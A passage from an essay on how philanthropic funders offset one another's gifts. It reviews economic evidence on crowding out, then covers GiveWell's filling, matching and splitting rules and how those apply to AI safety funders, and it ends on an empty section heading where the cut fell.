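Part of this gap comes from different views of the risk. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in the comments on the reply, argued that if donors save their money until after an intelligence explosion, humanity will by then either have lost or be winning with plenty of funds. Carol N answered that MacAskill expects the futures in which humanity survives to vary enormously in quality. If so, steering towards the best of them could matter more than preventing extinction, and donors might see more clearly how to do it once the explosion has begun. A donor who mainly fears extinction would then value a saver's money far less than the saver does, even if they agree on when the explosion will happen.

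## Evidence on how far funders offset one another

The examples so far use an assumed offset fraction. Economists have estimated it, or something close to it, from laboratory games, charities' accounts and government budgets, and their results range from almost complete offset to strong crowding in. They have mostly studied governments and ordinary donors, and have paid much less attention to how one foundation responds to another's grant.

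### Laboratory games and warm glow

A laboratory can come closer than real life to the assumptions of the neutrality theorem. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, recruited 108 economics students to play in groups of three. Each player could put up to seven tokens into a shared fund, and a printed table showed what they would earn from every combination of choices. Players who cared only about their own earnings would each put in three tokens, although the group would do best if each put in six. Some groups played a version with a tax that automatically put two of each player's tokens into the fund. The theorem predicts that these players would add one token each instead of three, leaving the fund the same size as without the tax.

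Untaxed players contributed 2.78 tokens on average, and taxed players contributed 3.35, including the two compulsory ones. The two-token tax raised contributions by only 0.57, so players offset 71.5% of it. Players changed groups every four rounds, and the offset rose to 84% in the last round with each group, when they could no longer influence the same partners. *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis* (Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, 2004) repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out.

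The usual explanation for an incomplete offset is warm glow, the satisfaction people get from their own giving. *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni, 1990) added it to the standard model, in which donors care only about the total. If someone else gives a dollar, I would lose some of that satisfaction by cutting my own gift, so I cut it by less than a dollar. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Taxed players also knew that their partners would contribute at least two tokens each, so they may have worried less about being exploited, which could also explain the incomplete offset.

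In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014) tested the idea with a real charity. They paired each participant with a child whose home had extensive fire damage. Participants could donate money for the American Red Cross to buy books for that child, and the experimenters were the only other donors. Participants offset 97% of any money moved from their own budget to the books when the experimenters were giving little, and 82% when the experimenters were giving a lot. Warm glow was present, but on average it was less than one-twentieth as strong as the wish to see the child get books.

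Their model shows why the offset falls as others give more. A donor maximises

(1 − α − β) ln *c* + α ln *G* + β ln *g*

where *c* is the money the donor keeps, *G* is the charity's total and *g* is the donor's own gift. The weight β measures warm glow. Suppose α is 0.4, β is 0.1, and the donor has $100. If nobody else gives, the donor gives $50. If someone then moves $10 from the donor to the charity, the donor cuts that gift by about $8.80, an offset of 88%. If others were already giving $100, the donor would give only $27, and the same transfer would reduce this by about $4.30, an offset of 43%. The charity is already well funded in the second case, so warm glow accounts for more of what the donor still gives. Foundations may have something similar, such as an attachment to long-standing grantees. If so, it would protect a hedge most in areas that already have plenty of money.

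These percentages are probably too high for an ordinary gift. In the experiments, the extra money came from the donors themselves, as the neutrality theorem assumes. When an outsider adds new money, the donor is no poorer and so withdraws less, as B did in the earlier 40/60 example.

### Government grants and fundraising

Outside the laboratory, a charity that receives a grant may stop asking other people for money. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, separated this from donors' own decisions to give less. They studied the tax returns of 8,062 American charities, mostly in social services and housing, from 1985 to 2002. An extra $1,000 of government money reduced private donations by $727. In their preferred estimate, donors responded directly by giving $45 more, but charities cut their fundraising by $137, which cost them $772 in donations. Donors'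 direct response accounts for between 0% and 30% of the fall in donations, depending on which types of charity the sample includes.

The distinction matters because a funder can require a charity to keep fundraising as a condition of a grant, but can't require other donors to keep giving. Without that condition, the reason other money stopped coming makes little difference to the charity's budget.

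Simple comparisons of grants and donations can hide crowding out altogether. A hurricane, for example, increases both government grants and private donations to the charities that respond to it. Economists therefore look for something that changes a charity's grants without otherwise affecting its donations. *Crowding Oot* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013) used the seniority and party membership of federal politicians from each Canadian province. A simple comparison of the charities in its data showed no crowding out. Using the political measures, the paper found that each dollar of government money reduced private funding by at least 83 cents, and perhaps by the whole dollar.

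The Canadian records cover more than 13,000 charities and distinguish individual donors from institutions. For a given amount of fundraising, individuals gave more after a government grant, perhaps because they took it as a sign of quality. Foundations and other charities gave less, and they accounted for about a third of the total crowding out, which suggests that institutions withdrew very roughly 30 cents for each dollar of government money. Andreoni and Payne think that institutions already know a charity's quality and finances well, so they mainly learn from a grant that their own money is less necessary. However, the records don't include how much charities spent on approaching each type of donor, so the separate estimates for individuals and institutions depend on an assumption that charities spread their fundraising efficiently.

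### Lottery grants in the United Kingdom

Researchers can also compare charities that won a grant with charities that applied and lost. If other funders respond by giving more to the charities that lost, the difference in income between the two groups will be smaller than the grant. *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) makes this comparison for 5,071 applications to a British programme funded by the National Lottery between 2002 and early 2006. About 61% succeeded, and the average grant was £151,295. Assessors scored each application, but committees could overrule the scores, so applicants with similar scores often had different results.

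On average, winners' incomes rose by just over 20% more than losers', and the two groups' incomes had been growing at similar rates before the decision. Among small charities, with incomes of £10,000–£100,000, each pound of grant money raised total income by 88p over three years and about £1 over five, so other funders seem to have offset almost none of it. Medium-sized charities, with incomes up to £1 million, gained 93p per pound over three years and £1.64 over five, which suggests crowding in.

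The result for medium-sized charities is less certain when the comparison covers only applicants whose scores could have led to either decision at the same meeting. Over three years these charities gained 48p per pound, which implies an offset of about half. Over five years they gained £1.11, but with a margin of error from about 20p to £2. For charities with incomes above £1 million, the grants were too small relative to income for the study to detect much.

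Andreoni and colleagues suggest that crowding out was low because the lottery usually paid for distinct new activities that charities might not have sought money for elsewhere. Grants may also have helped charities survive. With other characteristics held constant, winners were about 27% less likely to disappear from the records in a given period. A grant that keeps a charity open can bring in other funders' money years later.

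### Seed money

Some gifts soon attract others. For *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) wrote to 3,000 Florida households on behalf of a new university centre for environmental policy. They split the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a $3,000 computer. The letters said that the centre had already raised 10%, 33% or 67% of the cost, and half of them promised a refund if the appeal fell short.

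| Money already raised for each computer | Households that gave | Average gift | Total from 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 3.7% | $15.42 | $581 |
| $1,000 | 6.4% | $26.12 | $1,668 |
| $2,000 | 8.2% | $39.87 | $3,260 |

Raising seed money from the lowest level to the highest cost an extra $3,400 across two groups and increased household donations by $2,679, an offset fraction of about −0.8. The refund promise raised donations by 21%, a much smaller effect.

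Households may have taken the seed money as evidence that the centre was worth supporting, or thought that the appeal was now likely to succeed. They also couldn't see one another's gifts. Both groups with $2,000 of seed money needed only $1,000 more, but they gave $1,485 and $1,775. A foundation that checked the appeal's progress would presumably have stopped at $1,000. The experiment therefore shows that early money can help a project reach a threshold, but it is weak evidence of how a professional funder would respond to a grant.

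An outside research grant may attract further money even to well-established institutions. Andreoni and colleagues cite a study by Payne, which found that government grants to American universities increased private donations to them, and one by Laura Connolly, which found a positive correlation between universities' internal and external research funding. That correlation could mean only that good research attracts both.

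### Health aid and government budgets

Governments that receive foreign aid for health also pay for health care themselves, and they can cut their own spending when aid arrives. If we treat the health system as the recipient and the government as another funder, the amount the government cuts per dollar of aid is an offset fraction. Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated this fraction in *The Lancet* in 2010, using data from 1995 to 2006. *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed to Fully Measure the Displacement* (Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, 2013) restates their result as a fall of 46 cents in a government's own health spending for each dollar of aid it received (95% confidence interval 24 to 67 cents).

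Other researchers disputed the estimate, and one of the challenges failed. Batniji and Bendavid, two physicians at Stanford, argued in 2012 that outliers and questionable data had strongly influenced it. In *Retraction* (2012), they acknowledged that they had used a different statistical model from the one they described, and that the intended model produced an effect similar to the original estimate. That correction doesn't settle how accurate the underlying spending records are.

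Even if 46 cents is right on average, it may not apply to any particular country. Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, accepted that displacement happens but found that some countries' health spending stayed the same or rose with aid. They also cite an estimate of only 14 cents for low-income countries, and a study in which Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand spent more of their own money on HIV after donors increased their spending. They suggest that governments may be less likely to withdraw money when aid extends a programme than when it pays for something they already fund, which resembles the explanation for the British lottery results. *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (2026) also found that aid paid through government budgets displaces governments' own health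 spending.

Batniji and Bendavid argue that what the government does with the freed money matters more than how much it withdraws. A water treatment plant might do as much for health as the clinic the donor wanted, but new cars for the cabinet would not. According to the review *The impact of official development assistance for health on health outcomes*, the few studies of this question found that displacement made no difference to health outcomes. But Murray and colleagues point out that the data rarely show where the money goes. They also don't know whether governments restore their spending when aid falls, so a donor who leaves after a few years could leave a programme with a lasting budget shortfall.

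### What grantmakers and fundraisers report

Donors and fundraisers have their own impressions of how much funging happens. In one online discussion, a donor to animal charities asked whether giving $1,000 to a favourite charity would reduce later grants from larger funders by nearly $1,000, by about half, or hardly at all. Nobody offered a measured figure. One person pointed out that the main fund asks applicants what would happen if it turned them down, and guessed that a charity given a month's running costs would ask for a month's less money at its next application. The fund would then spend the difference on an applicant it had almost rejected. In that account, the donation is fully offset after a delay because the charity asks for less, much like the reduced fundraising in the American data.

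An experienced fundraiser thought that people describe displacement in theory more often than it happens in practice. But the fundraiser's reasons mostly concern how much harm displacement does, not how often it happens. The fundraiser said that a donor's next choice is usually a good charity too, and that a charity with enough money can send donors to another one. The fundraiser also thought that total giving hardly grows, which would make displacement between charities more common, but someone else replied that many donors could be persuaded to give more. These are impressions from a few people, none of whom were speaking about AI safety.

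### Which evidence applies to AI safety

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the offset fraction for AI safety funding. The field depends on a few professional funders who talk to one another, read each other's published grants and ask applicants about other support. Students in laboratory experiments know just as much about each other's contributions, but they have no staff, no long-term grantees and nothing else to fund. The households in Florida had almost no information.

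| Setting | Who could respond | Estimated offset fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory game with a tax | Students who knew the amount | 0.72, or 0.84 in final rounds |
| Government grants in the US | Donors, mainly because charities asked less | 0.73 |
| Government grants in Canada | Foundations and other charities only | Roughly 0.3 |
| Lottery grants to small UK charities | All other sources of income, over five years | About 0 |
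| Seed money in Florida | Households | −0.8 |
| Health aid | Recipient governments | 0.46 |

Canadian foundations and health ministries are probably the closest matches to AI safety funders, because both are organisations with their own budgets and some knowledge of what others give. Their behaviour suggests an offset fraction of perhaps 0.3 to 0.5 for AI safety. The true figure could be higher, since AI safety funders often know exactly who else is considering an applicant and can adjust a grant before making it. It could also be lower, or even negative, for a new research group that needs early money to hire staff. The lottery results make a lower or negative figure plausible, as does the field's rapid growth, which leaves many projects able to use more money than any one funder will give them.

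A range of 0.3 to 0.5 is narrow enough to settle some decisions. In the earlier choice between a target worth 10 units per dollar and an alternative worth 7, the break-even *f* was 0.75 when the donor valued freed money at 6 units, so the whole range favours the target. When freed money was worth nothing, the break-even *f* was 0.3, so every figure above 0.3 favours the alternative. At some values in between, the break-even *f* falls inside the range and the donor needs a better estimate. At 3 units, for example, it is about 0.43.

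### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

AI safety funders could measure the offset fraction with their own records. Suppose a funder scores its applicants and pays for those above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below it should be much alike, apart from the grant. Researchers could follow both groups for two or three years and record what every other funder gives them. The offset fraction is then

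*f* = (others' average gifts just below − others' average gifts just above) / difference in the funder's average grant

If the funder gives $200,000 to each applicant just above the line and nothing to those below, and other funders later give $90,000 to each applicant in the first group and $170,000 to each in the second, *f* is (170 − 90)/200, or 0.4.

This method is called a regression discontinuity design. The British study couldn't use it because the lottery committees had no fixed cut-off. An AI safety funder could set a cut-off or, for an even cleaner comparison, choose at random among borderline applicants. GiveWell's occasional checks on programmes it rejected can't show how much other funding its grants displace, because they include no matching group of programmes it funded.

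Researchers would need the scores of rejected applicants, which funders seldom publish, and they would have to ask applicants directly about private donations. They should count closed groups as receiving nothing, or the sample will contain only the rejected groups that found other money. They should also record how much each group asked other funders for, so that they can tell whether those funders turned the group down or the group stopped applying.

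The main obstacle is the number of applicants needed, because other funders' gifts vary widely from one group to another. If those gifts have a standard deviation of $300,000 and the funder's grant is $200,000, a study with 50 applicants on each side would estimate *f* to within about 0.6. An estimate of 0.4 would be consistent with anything from mild crowding in to complete offset. Narrowing the margin to 0.2 would take about 450 applicants on each side, so several funders would probably have to combine many years of applications.

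The small size of the field also biases the estimate of *f* upward. Suppose another funder withdraws $80,000 from a successful applicant and gives it to one just below the line. The comparison counts that money twice, so it shows a difference of $160,000 and an *f* of 0.8 instead of 0.4. Researchers could check for this by asking other funders how they spent the money they saved. Two other biases lower the estimate. Other funders may treat a rejection as a bad sign and give less to the rejected group, or they may expect the grant and hold back their own money before the decision, so applicants on both sides of the line lose it.

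The result would apply only to borderline applicants. *f* is probably higher for the strongest applicants, because several funders may be ready to pay for them. A funder that hedges between X and Y would also want a separate estimate for each area, because other funders may respond strongly in one and hardly at all in the other.

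## Filling, matching and splitting funding gaps

A large funder can set a rule in advance for how it will respond to other donors' gifts, and tell them what it is. That rule then largely determines the offset fraction smaller donors face. GiveWell had to choose such a rule in the mid-2010s because it was recommending charities to the public while also advising Good Ventures, which gave those charities about as much as all other donors combined.

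### The giver's dilemma

Suppose Alice and Bob are each willing to fill a charity's whole $100,000 funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to fill it, she can spend her money on something else. Bob can do the same if he learns her plans first, so each gains by keeping quiet and waiting. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) recommends that they tell each other the truth and pay $50,000 each. Donors who expect an honest, even split have less reason to hide their plans.

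In a comment on the post, Michelle Hutchinson suggested that donors with similar values could agree on the two best uses of their money and fund both. Alice and Bob need a fair division only if they disagree about what to fund next, as funders with rival models of AI risk usually will.

GiveWell faced a version of the dilemma that year with the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), a deworming charity. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million. A donor who planned to give SCI $1 million told GiveWell privately that they wanted it to get as close as possible to $8.3 million. The donor's gift, together with $3 million from Good Ventures and some other income, already put SCI on course for $6.3 million. GiveWell could therefore have steered other donors' money away from SCI, and the donor's $1 million would have added nothing to the total. If the donor had instead kept quiet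 until the end of the giving season, GiveWell would have found SCI another $1 million, and the donor's late gift would have brought the total to $7.3 million.

GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, midway between those two outcomes. It thought that fully using what the donor had said would be antagonistic and would teach donors to withhold such information, but that ignoring it would be unfair to others who relied on its advice. The donor agreed to the compromise, under which other donors offset half of the gift.

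Setting the target at $7.3 million, the midpoint between the two preferred totals of $6.3 million and $8.3 million, would have given the donor everything they could have gained by hiding their plans. Using the midpoint would also have rewarded exaggeration, since a donor who asked for $10 million could have raised the target to $8.15 million. Another commenter, David Barry, tried weighting each preferred total by the money behind it, which gave an average of $6.77 million. But he noticed that a donor who wanted SCI to have $25 million could raise the target by $4.35 million with a $1 million gift. Under GiveWell's method, a donor who already wants at least $7.3 million gains nothing by naming a higher figure.

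### Three rules for a large funder

By late 2015, GiveWell's four top charities could together use up to $227.5 million, and Good Ventures was willing to consider giving them anywhere from $0 to more than $100 million. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three rules for setting the amount.

Good Ventures could fill whatever gaps other donors left. Individuals do most of their giving in December, so Good Ventures could wait until February and pay the rest. The charities would get all the money they could use, and Good Ventures would spend no more than it had to. But each individual's gift would only save Good Ventures money. GiveWell thought most donors wouldn't notice this unless somebody told them, but it didn't want to offer advice that appealed only to people who misunderstood its effect.

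Good Ventures could instead match individual gifts dollar for dollar. This would give individuals a stronger reason to donate, but it would let them decide how much Good Ventures gave and to which charities. The result could be far too little funding, far too much, or funding for the wrong charities.

The last option was splitting. Good Ventures would decide what share of the gap it ought to pay and give exactly that, whatever anyone else did. For example, suppose a charity has a gap of $20 million and small donors are deciding whether to give it $4 million or $5 million:

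| Large funder's rule | Total if small donors give $4 million | Total if they give $5 million | Offset fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill what remains | $20 million | $20 million | 1 |
| Match each dollar | $8 million | $10 million | −1 |
| Pay half the gap | $14 million | $15 million | 0 |

Filling looks best for the charity in this table because the small donors keep giving. GiveWell expected many of them to leave eventually, and Good Ventures would then have to pay the whole $20 million. If Good Ventures filled every gap at the outset, GiveWell would have to stop recommending these charities to the public, and the charities could lose tens of millions of dollars a year in individual donations. GiveWell also thought individual giving could grow a great deal.

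Splitting can leave a charity short, as it does here, or give it too much if small donors cover more than their half. To deal with the second problem, GiveWell planned in 2014 to tell donors when a charity was sure to reach its maximum, but not to publish running totals, which would have let donors cancel out one another's gifts before that point.

### The 2015 split

GiveWell chose splitting, with an exception for the most valuable opportunities. GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015) ranks individual funding gaps instead of whole charities, because the first million dollars may do much more for a charity than the twentieth. The "must-fund" gaps included funding that would help a charity develop, such as $6.5 million for the Against Malaria Foundation to start work in a fifth country. GiveWell also wanted every top charity to receive at least $1 million, so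 that other organisations would have a reason to meet its standards. It wanted Good Ventures to pay for all the must-fund gaps, which came to $24.9 million, even if this discouraged other donors.

The must-fund gaps were part of a wider set that came to about $88.8 million. This set covered opportunities that were significantly better than giving poor people cash and that GiveWell would have been happy to offer individual donors as standalone options. Under the rule, Good Ventures should give the full cost of the must-fund gaps or half the cost of the wider set, whichever was larger. Half of the wider set, about $44.4 million, was larger, so GiveWell recommended that amount.

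Good Ventures started at the top of the ranking and worked down until the $44.4 million ran out, rather than paying half of each charity's gap. Deworm the World received $10.8 million of the $19 million it could use, while SCI received only $1 million of $26.3 million. GiveWell announced these grants alongside its advice to the public, so individuals knew what Good Ventures was giving before they made their own decisions.

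GiveWell and Good Ventures dropped this approach the next year. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he now thought the last dollar Good Ventures ever gave would probably do more good than a gift to GiveWell's top charities, though he was very unsure. As a rough illustration, he imagined four ways a much better use for billions of dollars might turn up, including work on AI or pandemics. If each had an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as the top charities, there was a 34% chance that at least one would. On average, the last dollar would therefore be about 1.7 times as good as a gift to the top charities, even if it did nothing otherwise.

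Taken literally, this estimate implied giving the top charities as little as possible. Good Ventures gave them $50 million anyway, partly because Karnofsky didn't want to make abrupt cuts based on a view that might soon change. Since then, Good Ventures has set its budget for these charities by its overall priorities rather than by the size of their funding gaps. When the budget is fixed, small donors can't reduce the total Good Ventures gives these charities, though they may still shift its money from one charity to another. In 2016 Karnofsky still favoured splitting as the default for the hardest coordination problems.

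### A mixed rule

The economist S. Nageeb Ali had not come across splitting before GiveWell asked him about it in 2016, but he considered it defensible. The large funder moves first, so individuals know how much is left for them to raise, and nobody has to negotiate with thousands of people. Ali compared it to a "1/*n* rule", in which *n* people who can't talk to one another each do 1/*n* of a job and, if everyone follows the rule, finish it exactly. The rule works well for equals but doesn't determine what share one large foundation should pay alongside many small donors.

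Ali was less keen on matching for GiveWell, because individuals' preferences might differ from Good Ventures'. He also said that economists had not settled whether people respond to a match by giving half as much. If they do, a donor who would have given $100 gives $50, the funder adds $50, and the charity still receives $100.

The conversation also produced a compromise between filling and splitting. Good Ventures would pay half of each gap, wait to see what individuals gave, and then pay part of what was left. In the $20 million example, it would give $10 million at first. If small donors then gave $4 million, it could pay half of the remaining $6 million, for a total of $17 million. If they gave $1 million more, the total would rise by only $0.5 million, so the offset fraction is 0.5.

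Good Ventures could instead promise that each charity would get at least 80% of its gap, or $16 million here. Small donors would then have no effect on the total until they had given $6 million, after which each further dollar would add a dollar. An individual who didn't know what the others were giving couldn't tell whether their gift mattered. Paying half of the remainder avoids this problem, since every gift has some effect, but it guarantees the charity less.

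### Objections to partial funding

Hoffman (2017) criticized splitting at length in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*. Hoffman found it strange that a foundation with around $10 billion to give away would leave gaps at charities it considered outstanding. If the charities were among its best uses of money, it should fund them fully, and if not, it should stop funding them.

GiveWell feared that donors would leave if Good Ventures promised to fill every gap, but Hoffman saw no sign that donors had begun to exploit Good Ventures. Hoffman compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best over time if both cooperate, and asked why Good Ventures should be the first to stop cooperating. Even if Good Ventures did have to settle on a fair share, Hoffman thought its size made 80% or more fairer than half.

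Hoffman also thought partial funding misled the public. Donors might take Good Ventures' grants as proof that the charities were among its best options, and the remaining gaps as proof that it couldn't afford to give more. Hoffman called this "funding gap theater" and proposed refunds for donors who felt misled.

Karnofsky replied in the comments on *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*. He said that splitting was an attempt to reach the result that a friendly discussion with individual donors would have produced, had one been possible, and not a hostile move. In 2015 he had thought that Good Ventures' last dollar would do slightly less good than a gift to the top charities. Filling the gaps would therefore have led Good Ventures' own money to do a little more good, but he guessed that this gain would be outweighed because the donors it displaced would have used their money less well.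 He also worried that a policy of full funding would be hard to reverse. In response to the charge of misleading people, he noted that GiveWell had said openly that Good Ventures was declining to pay more than what it considered its share.

A reader of Hoffman's post argued that if two funders cooperated fully, one wouldn't be left to pay for the whole of a shared priority, because it would then be subsidising the other's second choice. Hoffman replied that donors could keep one another informed and that Good Ventures could fill gaps as they appeared, or count any excess against the charity's needs the following year. These measures would prevent overfunding, but would do so by offsetting other people's gifts. Another reply is that the costs may even out over time if both funders pay in full for whatever good projects they find. That seems reasonable for two foundations of similar size, but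 less so for a foundation and many small donors.

### Why half?

According to *GiveWell money moved in 2015*, other donors gave almost $40 million through GiveWell that year, compared with the $44.4 million from Good Ventures, so Good Ventures gave about 53% of the total. Its share rises to about 64% if we include $1 million for other promising charities and a separate three-year, $25 million grant to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. Hoffman's figure of 80% or more reflects how much money Good Ventures had, not how much it was giving each year.

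Karnofsky didn't want to base the share on current giving, because he expected individuals to give more in future and a share that followed their giving would have offset the increase. He thought half was within the range of fair long-term shares. It was also a round number that had plainly not been adjusted to fit a forecast, which made the commitment easier to believe.

His argument depends on where displaced donors would give instead. Karnofsky guessed that their money would do less good, but critics pointed out that this was only a guess and that very large sums depended on it. Full funding might instead have freed small donors to look for new projects that large funders had missed. It could also have attracted more people to work at charities that no longer had to worry about money. But GiveWell's donors may have cared about particular charities and not have wanted to follow its advice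 to others.

The answer might be different in AI safety. A small donor with specialist knowledge who finds their favourite research group fully funded may well know of another group that needs money. Filling is then less wasteful, at least if the large funder and the small donor broadly agree about which groups are good.

### Needs that carry over to the next year

Splitting achieves its intended offset fraction of zero only if the large funder calculates its share once. Suppose a charity's gap lasts until somebody fills it, and every year a large funder pays half of what is left. A small donor gives $100 just after the large funder's grant. The next year's gap is $100 smaller, so the large funder gives $50 less. The gap is still $50 smaller than it would have been, so the large funder gives $25 less the year after that, and then $12.50 less. The small donor's gift has kept half of its effect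 after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three.

More frequent calculations make this worse. If a large funder paid half of the remaining gap every day from 1 to 31 December, it would fill all but about 47 cents of a $1 billion gap. Another donor's gift early in the month would add almost nothing to the final total, even though the large funder followed the splitting rule every day.

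Many needs don't last this long. A research group that can't pay a good candidate this year may never get another chance to hire them. Suppose that a share *x* of unmet need lapses each year before the large funder's next grant. Of the small donor's $100, the amount that would have gone to lapsing needs, or $100 × *x*, is a real gain. The rest paid for needs that would have lasted until the next year, when the large funder would have met half of them. The other half would again have been at risk of lapsing, and so on. The share of the gift that the recipient gains in the long run is therefore

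*x* + *x*(1 − *x*)/2 + *x*[(1 − *x*)/2]² + … = *x* / (1 − (1 − *x*)/2)

| Share of unmet need that lapses each year | Share of a gift's effect that remains |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% |

The gift keeps even less of its effect if the large funder pays a larger share. With a quarter of unmet need lapsing each year, the gift would keep 29% of its effect instead of 40% if the funder paid 80% of what remained each year, as Hoffman's argument might suggest.

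GiveWell's method allowed for some carry-over. In 2015 the Against Malaria Foundation was negotiating net distributions worth $70.4 million. GiveWell subtracted the $18.5 million the charity already held and the $1.6 million it expected to receive, and put the gap at $50.3 million. Any gift still unspent a year later would reduce the next gap in the same way. In 2014 GiveWell had acknowledged that gifts in one year might reduce gifts in the next, but it considered the link rough and indirect, and some cancelling out over long periods acceptable. The problem was more or less serious depending on how many of the charities' unmet needs persisted, and GiveWell's posts on splitting include no estimate of this.

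A growing organisation may avoid the problem. If an early gift lets a new research group hire people who then need salaries and computing power, its funding gap will be larger next year, and the large funder may give more. A large funder could also pay half of only the new needs each year. Small donors' gifts would then keep their full effect, but nobody would be obliged to meet the older needs.

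Carry-over matters less to a donor who expects AI to arrive soon. Under splitting, a gift to urgent work has its full effect at once and the large funder offsets it only in later grants, so none of it would be offset if an AI takeover happened before the next grant. A large funder that fills gaps instead offsets the gift immediately.

### Matching in AI safety

Matching has become fairly common in AI safety. Open Philanthropy once gave $2 for every $1 that others donated to two pooled funds, up to a limit, as *EA Funds organisational update* describes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises wealthy funders on grants, introduced a matching programme in 2025. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. About $9.7 million of this, or 28%, depended on recipients raising money elsewhere,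 including $1.39 million of the $1.61 million recommended for MIRI.

Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose how many matching dollars they want for each outside dollar. In an example from the fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, a group asks for $35,000 outright, plus $2 for each outside dollar it raises. If the fund recommends $100,000 in total, the other $65,000 is a matching pledge, and the group has to raise $32,500 to claim all of that. Each outside dollar up to that point brings in two more, so *f* is −2. Once the pledge is used up, *f* is zero for this funder.

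The programme is meant both to let other donors influence how much a group receives and to make groups less dependent on one funder. But some of the money it matches would have come anyway. A donation counts even if the donor had already planned it or had never heard of the pledge, provided the group receives it in time. The fund gives more weight to applicants who accept matching pledges because it counts the outside money as part of the pledge's value. That extra weight is too large to the extent that the money would have come anyway. An outside donor still has leverage if Tallinn would otherwise keep the matching money, but less if he would have spent it on something the donor also values.

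### Moving the field's total with a small budget

Suppose B has $90 million and thinks 30% of the field's money should go to theoretical research (X) and 70% to experimental research (Y). A has $10 million and wants 80% to go to X. B is considering three rules. It could wait for A to give and then fill both areas up to its own targets of $30 million and $70 million. It could pay 90% of each target whatever A does. Or it could set aside $10 million to match A's gifts and divide its other $80 million 30/70.

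| B's rule | X's total if A funds X | X's total if A funds Y |
|---|---|---|
| Filling | $30 million | $30 million |
| Splitting | $37 million | $27 million |
| Matching | $44 million | $24 million |

If B fills the gaps A leaves, it cancels the effect of A's choice, as in the earlier 40/60 example. If B splits the gaps instead, A can move its own $10 million, and if B matches A's funding, that effect doubles.

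Because of A's influence, B accepts a division it likes less. With the logarithmic values used earlier, a 37/63 split is as bad for B as losing about 1% of the field's money, and a 44/56 split is as bad as losing about 4%. For A, moving from 30/70 to 37/63 is as good as a 16% increase in funding for both areas.

B might accept this drawback to keep A in the field. If A realises that B will cancel out its choices, A may take its $10 million to another cause, and the field then loses 10% of its money. Splitting is therefore better for B than filling if filling has more than about a one-in-ten chance of driving A away. Matching makes sense only if splitting wouldn't keep A, or if matching would persuade A to give more.

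B also has to choose its share without considering what A is likely to do. If B knows that A always gives X $10 million, it can declare that its fair share is two-thirds of X's target and all of Y's. The field then ends at 30/70, as it would if B filled gaps, although B can truthfully say it is splitting. A round share that applies equally to both areas is harder to manipulate. Funders who can talk to each other can also agree on shares, for example in proportion to their budgets.

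B can undo A's influence more slowly when it recalculates X's gap the next year. If groups working on X save $7 million of the $37 million they receive, and B subtracts their savings from the next year's target, X's gap falls from $30 million to $23 million and B's 90% share of it falls by $6.3 million. A can reduce this risk by paying for things that groups will use up soon, such as salaries and computing time, and by asking B whether it subtracts savings.

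Filling already happens in AI safety to some extent. In one online discussion, a grantee said that Open Philanthropy had agreed to fund the lower of two proposed budgets, minus the $200,000 the grantee had just received through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The grantee understood why Open Philanthropy hadn't wanted to pay the full amount, but was uneasy that it had kept the whole saving without talking to the other funder. Another researcher, whose grant Open Philanthropy had reduced in the same way, thought this entirely reasonable because the grant was for a fixed period of work and he had no use for more money.

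Matching gives a small funder the most influence per dollar, but only over groups the large funder has already chosen. A donor who thinks alignment is very hard could use Tallinn's pledge to bring MIRI more money in 2025, but would have had no such leverage at a group without a pledge, however promising it looked on their own model.

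## Sharing costs by agreement between funders

A funder can adopt filling, matching or splitting without consulting the others. Funders who talk to each other can also make their gifts conditional on each other's gifts, on terms that suit their disagreement.

### A trade between two funders

In the earlier example with three areas, A and B have $50 million each. A values theoretical research (X) and the training programme (Z) equally, B values experimental research (Y) and Z equally, and each area gets $33.3 million if the funders act separately. Suppose they agree that A will move $1 million from X to Z and B will move $1 million from Y to Z. A loses $1 million in X and gains $2 million in Z, which it estimates is as good as a 1.4% increase in funding for both areas. B gains just as much by its own estimate.

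They can keep trading at this rate until each has moved $8.3 million, which brings Z to $50 million and the gain to 6%. About three-quarters of the gain comes from the first half of the trade, so A and B do not need to find the exact optimum before they start. They also do not need to agree about X and Y. If B thinks X is worthless, B will be even happier for A to move money out of it.

A rule that B sets alone can't easily achieve this. If B promises to pay half of Z's funding gap, B still has to decide how large the gap is, and has no reason to consider Z's value to A when doing so. A trade gives B a reason, because A pays B to take that value into account.

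But both funders have to keep their word. Suppose B moves its $8.3 million first. A's best response is then to cut its own gift to Z from $16.7 million to $12.5 million, which leaves X and Z with $37.5 million each. This makes A 12.5% better off than with no deal, about twice what it would gain by keeping its promise, and B 8% worse off. Funders who expect to deal with each other every year have a good reason not to cheat. They can also trade in instalments, so that neither gets far ahead of the other in meeting its commitments.

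Another solution is to make gifts legally or mechanically conditional. Brandt and colleagues credit the computer scientists Conitzer and Sandholm with perhaps the first work on designing such a system for charity. Donors write offers that depend on how much others give and to which charities, and a program looks for a set of gifts that satisfies the offers. Conitzer and Sandholm studied how hard that search is for a computer.

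### How Lightcone Commons divides the bill

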